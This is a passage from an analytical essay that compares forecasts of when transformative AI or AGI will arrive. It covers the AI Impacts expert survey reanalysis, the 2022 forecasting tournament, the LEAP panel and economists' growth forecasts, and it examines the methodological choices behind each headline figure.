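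He could apply it after capping the extreme answers, but to reproduce the ordinary mean he had to raise every probability below about 10% to 10% and lower every probability above about 90% to 90%. He considers that an extreme level of distrust, especially as the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% years. Most people's probability of FAOL by 2050 is far below 10%, so the published method in effect discounts a large part of the sceptics' confidence.

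### One curve for both questions

Adamczewski also merged the answers on HLMI (tasks) and FAOL (occupations), since he regards them as two wordings of one question. Because 1,714 people had answered about tasks and only 774 about occupations, he resampled the occupation answers to give both wordings equal weight.

| Curve from the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year | After-2050 probability (derived) |
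|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 46–49% |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 80–82% |
| Both combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | about 78% |

(The FAOL median in his table is 2110, where the survey paper has 2116. The difference is too small to matter at 2050.)

The combined curve puts about 78% of the probability after 2050, close to the FAOL figure, although half its weight comes from the HLMI answers. Taking the mean would have given about 64%, the simple average of the two published curves. The 14-point difference comes almost entirely from using the median, because the flexible curves change so little.

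The combined curve also reaches 80% earlier than either of the two published curves it combines, which no average of the two could do. This is because a minority of sceptics flattens the published curves, while the median is unaffected by how low their probabilities are. The FAOL date of 2843 results from that minority's answers and does not show what researchers collectively think about the 29th century.

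So the median raises the probability of late arrival and lowers that of very late arrival. If straight lines join his three points, the combined curve gives a probability of about 55% for arrival between 2051 and 2100 and 23% for arrival later or never. The published HLMI curve gives only 21% to 24% for 2051 to 2100.

Adamczewski argues for merging the questions partly because, when authors publish two headline figures, most readers see only one or choose the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

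One possible objection to merging the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is that the resulting number describes nobody's opinion. In defense of merging, AI Impacts already pools answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms of a question, which also differ widely. That is a fair point about consistency, but those two forms are designed to ask about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL have separate definitions. A reader who thinks the differences between the definitions matter can reject the merged curve and still accept the pooling of the two forms.

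He has very high confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement, high confidence in the flexible curves and moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He has very low confidence in using the median, which he chose mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. That choice adds 14 points to the after-2050 probability, so the 78% is better read as the upper end of a range that starts at about 64%. The 64% depends on giving the two questions equal weight. Weighting them by the number of people who answered would lower it to about 57%.

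### How far the respondents disagree

A single curve also doesn't show how widely the respondents disagree. Of the respondents behind the merged curve, a quarter gave less than a 1% chance that the event would happen by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The middle half therefore gave a 40% to 99% chance that it would not happen by then. Their estimates of the chance that it would happen by 2103 ranged from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski shows the middle half because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

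Some of this spread comes from the survey's design rather than from disagreement among researchers, because the merged data combine answers to four versions of the question. But people who saw identical wording also disagreed widely. When the fixed-years form asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the respondent at the 15th percentile said 10% and the one at the 85th said 95%.

Individual FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with fewer people in between. Averaging them gives a middling probability that few respondents hold. HLMI forecasts also vary widely, but they do not divide as sharply.

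The narrow shaded bands on the published graphs can make respondents seem to agree more than they do. The bands show how precisely the survey has measured the average answer, and that precision improves with the number of respondents whether or not they agree. Grace and colleagues note that the band is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because individual views had converged.

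### What the survey's authors have said

AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its website. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the survey paper, announced it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He credited it with "several improvements over the earlier analysis" and recommended it to readers. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts also planned to use his code for future rounds of the survey.

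The headline numbers have not changed, however. When the 2023 paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues still fitted gamma curves, took the mean and reported HLMI and FAOL separately. The 2024 round also has a separate date for each question, judging by Portfolio's account. If using the median instead of the mean raised the merged 2024 figure by as much as it did in 2023, the after-2050 probability would go from about 57% to about 70%. That is only a guess, since the shape of the answers may have changed.

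Katja Grace's methodology FAQ for AI Impacts, also from October 2025, lists as one of the survey's most serious limitations that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". Her reasons are that the predictions change with the wording of the question and that people who disagree so much must mostly be far from correct. She adds that this does not show whether the group's combined judgment is any good, and she suggests treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The FAQ does not discuss curve fitting or the choice between mean and median.

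Her remedy for the effect of wording is to ask in several ways and pool the answers. This keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary choice, but it brings the pooled figure close to the truth only if the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years forms err in opposite directions by similar amounts. The survey gives no particular reason to expect that. The 2023 researchers' after-2050 probability for HLMI, published as 46%, was nearer 35% or 40% if the fixed-probabilities form is the better one, and about 60% if the fixed-years form is.

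## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panel that followed it

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts, some on AI and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The institute wanted more effort from them than ESPAI requires of researchers, who answer once, on their own, and lose nothing if they are wrong. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which participants revised their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes for good explanations.

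Accuracy is harder to reward when the answer will not be known until 2100. For such questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict other participants' forecasts and earn more the closer they come. This encourages them to consider what a careful outsider would conclude from the same evidence, but it does not penalize errors that everyone shares.

The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their answers reflect what fairly careful people thought before most of the public had used a large language model.

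### Leaving the verdict to one philosopher

One XPT question relied on Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, to decide whether AGI had arrived. Forecasters estimated the probability that he would have affirmed its existence by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Letting Nick Bostrom decide whether AGI exists avoids the need for a definition that will still make sense in fifty years, and it prevents a system from satisfying the letter of a checklist while missing its point. But the forecast then also depends on whether Bostrom says AGI exists. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to AGI by 2050 and thinks there is an 80% chance Bostrom would have said so by then if it existed. She should answer 24%, which raises her after-2050 probability from 70% to 76% without any change in her view of the technology. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the things that could make the event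 very unlikely. Bostrom was born in 1973, so the probabilities for 2100 can hardly be about what he will say in person.

Bostrom could also affirm AGI early, after seeing one impressive system but before it affected jobs or growth, and forecasters who expected this would give higher probabilities. The published medians do not separate forecasters' expectations about Bostrom's judgment from their views about AI.

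| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2050 (derived) | 2051–2100 (derived) | After 2100 or never (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 54.3% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 54.5% | 39.5% | 15% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 54% | 41% | 13% |

Fewer than half of the 80 superforecasters and at most 15 of the 89 experts answered this question. The median for the five AI experts is the third-highest answer. Some individual forecasts were far from the medians: one team's notes include arguments for 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, while another's include arguments for close to 0% by 2030 and 15% to 40% by 2050.

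The two groups' medians also imply different trends in the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The superforecasters' rate doubles from about 1.1% a year between 2030 and 2050 to about 2.3% between 2050 and 2100, while the experts' rate is nearly constant, at 2.9% and then 2.6%.

AI researchers answering ESPAI in the same year gave a 59% or 60% chance that machines able to do every task would arrive after 2050, and an 87% chance for machines able to do every occupation. The superforecasters' 79.5% falls between those figures, and the XPT experts' 54.5% is a little below the lower one.

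### The same people on other questions

The XPT also had a question that didn't rely on a judge. It concerned the year in which a single publicly known "advanced AI" system would pass the checklist of four tests that includes the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median estimates of the years by which this would be 5%, 50% and 95% likely were 2035, 2060 and 2120. The medians for all experts combined were 2029, 2046 and 2097. Interpolating between those points, with either a straight line or a constant hazard rate, gives a 65% to 68% probability of a date after 2050 for the superforecasters and 42% to 47% for the experts.

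These figures are lower than for the Bostrom question, as one would expect if passing four tests is easier than convincing Bostrom. Some teams still thought the checklist was an odd target. In the notes that Hadshar quotes, one team observed that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly those four abilities, so the world might have to wait for a much more capable system that passed the tests as a by-product. Another pointed out that the question might never resolve if researchers lost interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which could make forecast dates for this checklist later.

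The institute then sent out a questionnaire between November 2022 and February 2023. It offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork, but more people filled it in. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 13% to AGI by 2070. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation caused by AI. The median was 25% among the 59 experts and 20% among the 23 of them who were AI experts. The superforecasters' median implies at least an 87% chance of no AGI by 2050, or about 92% if the 13% accumulates evenly from 2022.

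The order of these answers makes sense, since the bar rises from the checklist to Bostrom's verdict to full substitution for labor, and the after-2050 probability rises with it. The size of the gaps is harder to accept. The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% to 50% chance that Bostrom will have declared AGI by 2070, compared with 13% for full substitution. Someone who held both views would expect that, in most futures where Bostrom has declared AGI by 2070, AI still cannot cheaply replace human workers. That is possible to believe, but it is odd for so many people to believe it.

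Part of the gap may come from who answered each question. Only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters who replied to the questionnaire had also forecast the Bostrom question. Hadshar confirms that these 30 gave the same Bostrom medians as the full group, but they may still have been more bullish about AI than the other 48. If they were, the two medians could differ even though each person's answers were consistent.

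Differences in membership cannot explain the contradictions within the questionnaire. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least a half, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years. Among experts the shares were about 36% and 61%. The two extra years, from 2070 to 2072, could not account for these gaps. The experts' answers on economic growth were even less consistent, with a higher median probability for 2070 than for 2100. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent, and that they gave later dates when the institute asked about AGI directly than when it asked through Bostrom or a checklist.

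Four months of argument also did little to settle the disagreement between the groups. On the Bostrom question, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts tripled (though with only five experts, one person changing their answer can do that). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither specialists nor generalists materially changed the other side's views on threats to humanity, the tournament's main subject. The paper suggests this is because, as the risk of embarrassing feedback moves into the distant future, people stop weighing evidence and look for whatever confirms their existing view.

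The superforecasters' probability that transformative AI will arrive after 2050 ranges from about 65% to about 92%, depending on the question. The widely quoted 80% comes from a question that about 30 of them considered at length, and the 92% from a questionnaire that nearly all of them filled in with no reward for accuracy. Neither figure is clearly the better measure of what they believe.

### Why the teams expected a long wait

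Several teams doubted that bigger models trained on more data would be enough to reach AGI. They thought it needed at least one conceptual breakthrough, and nobody knows how to predict when that would happen. One team argued that earlier approaches to machine learning had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits, and that forecasters can't tell where an S-shaped curve will level off while they are on its steep part. Another expected training data to run short, since most of what people do leaves no digital record. Teams also doubted that spending on training could keep growing at its recent pace.

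AI systems had become good at one task after another, but only where large sets of reliable data existed, and some forecasters thought combining these abilities in one system would be far harder than acquiring each one. Others replied that DeepMind's Gato, a single model that played games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm, had already shown that one system could combine different abilities.

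The teams also had to allow for events that stop research, such as wars, recessions, legislation, deliberate slowdowns, sabotage, or a catastrophe unrelated to AI. ESPAI instructs respondents to set major disruptions aside when answering its HLMI question, so these events account for some of the extra probability that superforecasters put after 2050, though the notes do not show how much. One forecaster allowed for "never" on the checklist question because, at long dates, the chance of human extinction exceeded 5%. The team that defended 100% by 2050 contradicted itself by naming a non-AI catastrophe as the most likely thing to prevent AGI by then.

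Much of the disagreement was about which track record to trust. According to one team, members with early dates were projecting from the models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates were thinking of about 75 years of repeated, mistaken predictions of imminent success. Forecasters several times cited Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for optimistic technology forecasts, as a cautionary example. Others cited the recent record of machine learning, in which researchers had reached milestones sooner than expected. The record of failed predictions is longer, but the machine learning record is about the kind of system now in question, and researchers have since reached more milestones early.

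### The panel's date for AGI

Unlike the XPT, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows the Forecasting Research Institute to question the same people again. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

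Wave 8 had a two-part question on AGI. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work and at limited cost. A footnote in the same post gives a looser but more demanding definition, a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so the dates in the main text may not apply to it.

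The 40% by 2050 derived earlier is half of the median expert's 80%, because the median year was 2050. The same calculation with the lower and upper quartiles gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

| Expert probability that a majority agrees AGI exists | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming it happens before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Without that assumption (derived) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

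The experts' remaining 60% consists of 40 points for arrival between 2051 and 2100 and 20 points for later or never. Their unconditional median is around 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's headline. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, with a median of 2047 if it does arrive by then. If their curve is about as steep as the experts', they give roughly a 56% chance of arrival after 2050 or never.

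The 60% is approximate because the institute published the median of each of the two answers, and the product of two medians may not equal the median of the products. An example with three invented panelists shows the problem.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

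The first two medians match the LEAP experts' and multiply to 40%, but the median panelist gives only 32% by 2050, leaving 68% after it. Rearranging the middle column can instead put the median panelist above the product. If A says 50%, B says 90% and C says 20%, the medians are still 80% and 50%, but the median panelist gives 47.5%. The product would be exactly right if ranking people by their confidence that AGI will arrive gave the same order as ranking them by their confidence that it will come early. The two rankings are probably similar, since both answers reflect how optimistic someone is about AI, so an error of a few points either way seems more likely than one of eight.

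Majority agreement also takes time. If it took five years for half the panel to recognise a qualifying system, the probability that such a system exists by 2050 would equal the probability of agreement by 2055, about 47%. The after-2050 probability for the system would be about 53%.

In Wave 8, the institute also asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by how much they change society. The answers come closer to measuring transformative AI than AGI forecasts do. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, where the institute places agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, and superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Experts therefore gave a 35% chance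 of an impact at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2040, and superforecasters 31.5%. Neither group can have more than about two-thirds of its probability for such an impact after 2050, and at a constant hazard rate both would have about half.

Experts gave a 35% chance of a transformation by 2040, but only about a 20% chance that a majority of the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI had been achieved. The first figure is an average and the second a product of medians, which may explain some of the difference. AI could also transform the economy before it meets a strict definition of AGI, or before a panel agrees that it has.

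Superforecasters in the 2022 XPT gave a 79.5% chance that Bostrom's verdict would not come by 2050, while those in LEAP give less than 60% for the panel's verdict. The experts' figures are close, at 54.5% in the XPT and 60% in LEAP, but the LEAP experts are a much broader group, since the XPT drew many of its experts from people who study existential risk. The superforecasters are also no longer the more sceptical group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the panel's ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

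### When panelists predict one another's votes

In 2025, LEAP misreported the answers to a question that looks similar to the one on AGI. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The original version of the white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presented this as a 23% probability that the rapid scenario would happen.

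A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were almost certain of that result or thought it only slightly more likely than not. Similarly, a candidate who will probably get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

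A little algebra shows when the two coincide. Let p be the probability that the rapid scenario is the best match, a the share of the panel that would choose it if it is, and b the share that would choose it if it isn't. The expected share is

pa + (1 − p)b.

The expected share equals p if a is 100% and b is 0%, which would require the panel to judge unanimously and correctly. If a were 70% and b 15%, an expected share of 23% would correspond to a probability of only about 15%.

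One of the white paper's authors defended the design in the comments, arguing that asking forecasters to predict other people's judgments lets the institute reward them on questions that have no objective answer, and that the method relies on the crowd's combined judgment being good. The same author accepted that the paper had not made this clear. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge that reality best matches the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, who had pressed for the change, explained the problem at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). A commenter there added, in the method's favor, that people sometimes answer more honestly about what others think than about what they think themselves.

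The Wave 8 question on AGI avoids this error. Panelists gave the probability that a majority will agree AGI has arrived, so their answers can be read as ordinary probabilities. The objection still holds in part, because the event is a vote. Some panelists believed the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, according to the author who replied in the comments, while the critic thought the same scenario described something close to AGI. People who differ that much about the present may take a while to agree that AGI has arrived, and five years is a plausible guess.

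### How the near-term forecasts have scored

Some of the XPT's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Its companion post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks.

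| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

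Both groups expected progress to be slower than it was, the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability each group assigned to all four together, and the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the outcomes were far from independent, because language models improved at everything at once, and anyone who missed that would have missed on all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1, which still favors the experts' picture of AI, but much less strongly.

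Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups sometimes overestimated technological progress. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts expected machines to be removing 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the rules' success to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

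LEAP forecasters have made the same kind of error about AI. In Wave 4, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The forecast was too low, but the set had only 15 problems. According to a note under the post, earlier models had collectively solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five raised the total solved by any AI system by only two.

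Another forecast, from Wave 8, was nearly overtaken within three weeks. Panelists forecast how long a software task, in human working time, the best model would complete with 80% success at the end of 2026, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

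On the same benchmark, the experts put the 50% date for tasks of eight hours or more at 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours during 2026 means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the benchmark would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching eight hours only at the end of 2030 would mean doubling about once every three years. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow sharply from around the end of 2026. Superforecasters, who said 2028, expected a milder slowdown. An expected slowdown may well explain why the panel's figure of 60% for after 2050 is much higher than the figures from people who extrapolate current trends.

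How much misses on short-term questions should change anyone's view of 2050 depends on what caused them. If a superforecaster in the XPT underestimated how far AI had already come, so that everything will happen five years sooner than she thought, her probability for 2055 becomes her probability for 2050. With linear interpolation between the group's medians, her probability of arrival after 2050 falls only from 80% to 74%. If she instead underestimated the pace of progress, and everything after 2022 takes half as long as she expected, then what she expected by 2078 arrives by 2050, and her probability of arrival after 2050 falls to a little under 50%.

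The benchmark results do not clearly favor either account, but the panel repeatedly underestimated progress, as the XPT forecasters had three years earlier, and this looks more like a misjudged pace. However, several of the teams' reasons for late dates do not depend on benchmarks. A high score on competition mathematics is no evidence about whether a war or a ban will interrupt research, and only weak evidence about whether the least standardised parts of human work will take longest to automate. A forecaster who relied on those reasons could admit every benchmark error and still keep most of the probability she had assigned to arrival after 2050.

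The institute also cannot simply adopt the long-run views of the participants with the best record. Among the XPT forecasters, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks to humanity. That comparison concerned risks rather than dates, but it gives no reason to think that short-run accuracy identifies the people who are right about 2050.

The next real test is the Bostrom question, whose first date is the end of 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would have affirmed AGI by then, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only about 1.09, which would be almost no evidence about which group has the better view of what comes after 2050.

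## When the event is economic growth

Unlike the Bostrom question, a growth threshold can be checked against published statistics, without anyone's judgment. Defining transformative AI by such a threshold also puts nearly all of the probability after 2050.

The XPT asked whether, in any year up to 2100, world real GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Measuring against the previous peak stops a recovery from counting. If output fell by 20% and then grew by 20%, it would still be at 96% of the old peak. The threshold is about five times the recent growth rate of about 3% a year. World output doubles in 23 years at 3% growth and would double in five at 15%.

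### The same forecasters on growth and on AGI

The follow-up questionnaire repeated the growth question and also asked about the same event by 2070. Hadshar gives the medians.

| Event | Source | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% year by 2100 | Tournament | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| 15% year by 2100 | Questionnaire | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| 15% year by 2070 | Questionnaire | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
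| AGI by 2070 | Questionnaire | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The superforecasters' answers for 2070 imply at least a 96% chance that the event happens after 2050, if at all, and the experts' answers imply at least an 84% chance. If the probability accumulates evenly from 2022, these figures rise to about 98% and 91%. On the Bostrom question, they were 79.5% for superforecasters and 54.5% for experts.

The experts' numbers are shaky. The 25% comes from only five AI experts. The experts also gave a higher probability by 2070 than by 2100, which is inconsistent, and so did the superforecasters in their questionnaire answers. The wording may be the cause. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI" and then defined it by GDP, while the 2100 question mentioned only GDP. The label may have made people think about progress in AI, while GDP alone may have made them think about the long record of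 slow growth.

Dividing the growth answers by the AGI answers roughly shows how likely each group thinks AGI is to produce a year of 15% growth. For 2070, the ratio is 29% for superforecasters and 64% for experts. For 2100, where Bostrom's judgment decides whether AGI has arrived, it is 4% and 22%. These are ratios of medians, and they are too high if something other than AI could cause such growth. Superforecasters expect AGI to arrive this century but growth to stay below 15%, so most of their doubt about explosive growth has little to do with whether AGI arrives.

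### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this belief by asking people to assume very capable AI and then forecast the US economy. The study is a Chicago Fed working paper by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, who ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

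Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, then forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming each scenario. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Each capability has to be as cheap and reliable as a human. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how fast people would use it. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

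| Annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Overall median | Median if rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists and AI experts together give a median growth forecast of about 4% a year under rapid AI progress, close to the American average from 1951 to 1973. The economists' forecasts for that scenario imply a 2050 economy 25% larger than in their overall forecast. Labor force participation would fall from 62% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Even so, most adults would be working or looking for work twenty years after machines had overtaken them at most tasks.

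No group forecasts growth near 15%. Even assuming the rapid scenario, the median AI expert gives a 10% chance to growth above 9.3%. Growth of 15% in a year would be even harder for the whole world to reach. If the United States produces a quarter of world output and the rest of the world keeps growing at 3%, American output would have to rise by about 50% in one year. The survey could have missed a burst of growth that began in the 2030s and faded before 2045, but nothing in the medians suggests that many respondents had one in mind.

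The economists mostly gave reasons why AI's effect on growth would be delayed. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, and mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, an ageing population and trade wars. These are good reasons to expect little effect by 2030. They are weaker for 2050, since the scenario leaves twenty years for the obstacles to ease and for AI to improve further. The survey also displayed historical growth prominently beside the questions, and the researchers accept that this may have moved the forecasts closer to past rates.

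An earlier capability date would hardly change these growth forecasts. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 19% of the total variance in the economists' forecasts for 2050, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3%. Most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, contrary to Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about AI progress. This result partly reflects how little the economists expect rapid progress to add to growth. If it adds only one percentage point, two economists can disagree widely about its probability and still forecast nearly the same growth rate.

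### Why growth might follow capability quickly

The case for explosive growth starts from what limits growth now. In a standard model, output is

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a),

where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1. Investment adds machines but not workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. AI that can do any job removes this limit, because firms can then buy labor as they buy machines. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = A · K, and grows at the rate

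g = s · A − d,

where s is the share of output invested and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a machine produces as much in a year as it cost (A = 1), people invest 25% of output, and 10% of capital wears out. Growth is then 15% a year, without any new inventions.

If AI also does research, the growth rate itself climbs. Training a human scientist takes decades, while copying an AI one takes chips and electricity. Higher output funds more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise A, which raises output again. If output doubled in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, it would pass every finite level within twenty years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration.

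Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 review of such models by Trammell and Korinek, who found that automating both production and research could produce this kind of accelerating growth. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who in 2024 gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labor is developed. Even this estimate, which is among the more bullish in the economic literature, implies a late date for most forecasters. On those odds, someone certain that such AI will exist by 2050 would see at least a 50% chance that explosive growth comes after 2050 or never. For someone who gives such AI a 60% chance of existing by then, that figure would be at least 70%.

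### Bottlenecks, adoption and measurement

The main reply is that AI will not replace all labor at once. Suppose AI does 70% of the economy's work at no cost, but people must still do the other 30% and nothing can substitute for that work. Once everyone has moved into the remaining work, output is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as high as before. This gain happens only once. Spread over ten years, it adds about 13% a year, over twenty years 6% and over thirty years 4%. For this gain alone to produce steady growth of 15% a year, the whole change would have to take less than nine years.

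Slow adoption therefore lowers peak growth as well as delaying it, and if adoption is slow enough, annual growth never reaches 15%. Regulation matters most through this effect. A licensing rule that kept AI out of medicine for a decade would barely reduce the eventual gain, but it could easily keep growth below the threshold in every year.

Physical work is the most likely candidate for the stubborn 30%. The rapid scenario assumes capable robots, but factories still have to build millions of them, and power stations have to supply their electricity. Economists also expect spending to shift towards whatever AI does worst. They forecast that care and service jobs will make up 57% of the labor force by 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 52.5% in their overall forecast. Filippucci, Gal and Schief included this shift in their 2024 model and found that AI adds only 0.25 to 0.6 percentage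 points to productivity growth.

Other estimates are similar or lower. Aghion and Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and Acemoglu at about 0.07. Aghion and Bunel started from tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software, and Acemoglu from the adoption he considered realistic in the near term, so neither estimate is much help in predicting the effects of AI that could replace nearly all workers. Karger and colleagues similarly suggest that Acemoglu's pessimism and Trammell and Korinek's optimism are partly compatible, because they describe different levels of capability.

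Real GDP could also understate AI's effects, because it weights each good by what people spend on it. If AI made legal advice almost free, people would use far more of it, but its weight in GDP would shrink, so the measured gain could be much smaller than the gain to clients. Work that people get an AI to do at home, without paying anyone, would mostly not count.

### Is a 15% year a fair test?

Transformative AI is supposed to match the Industrial Revolution, but Britain's economy grew by only roughly 2% a year at the height of industrialization, far below the 15% threshold. The threshold can reasonably be defended as a multiple, since industrialization made growth several times faster than before and 15% is five times the current world rate. But there is no particular reason to require a fivefold increase rather than a doubling, and the AI experts' 5.3% under rapid progress is already more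 than double the recent American rate of 2.4%.

Forecasters do not seem to treat transformative AI and explosive growth as equivalent either. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the same economic questions, and its growth forecasts differed little from those in the main study. Two or three months later, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Unless they had changed their minds, many of them think AI could transform society without explosive growth.

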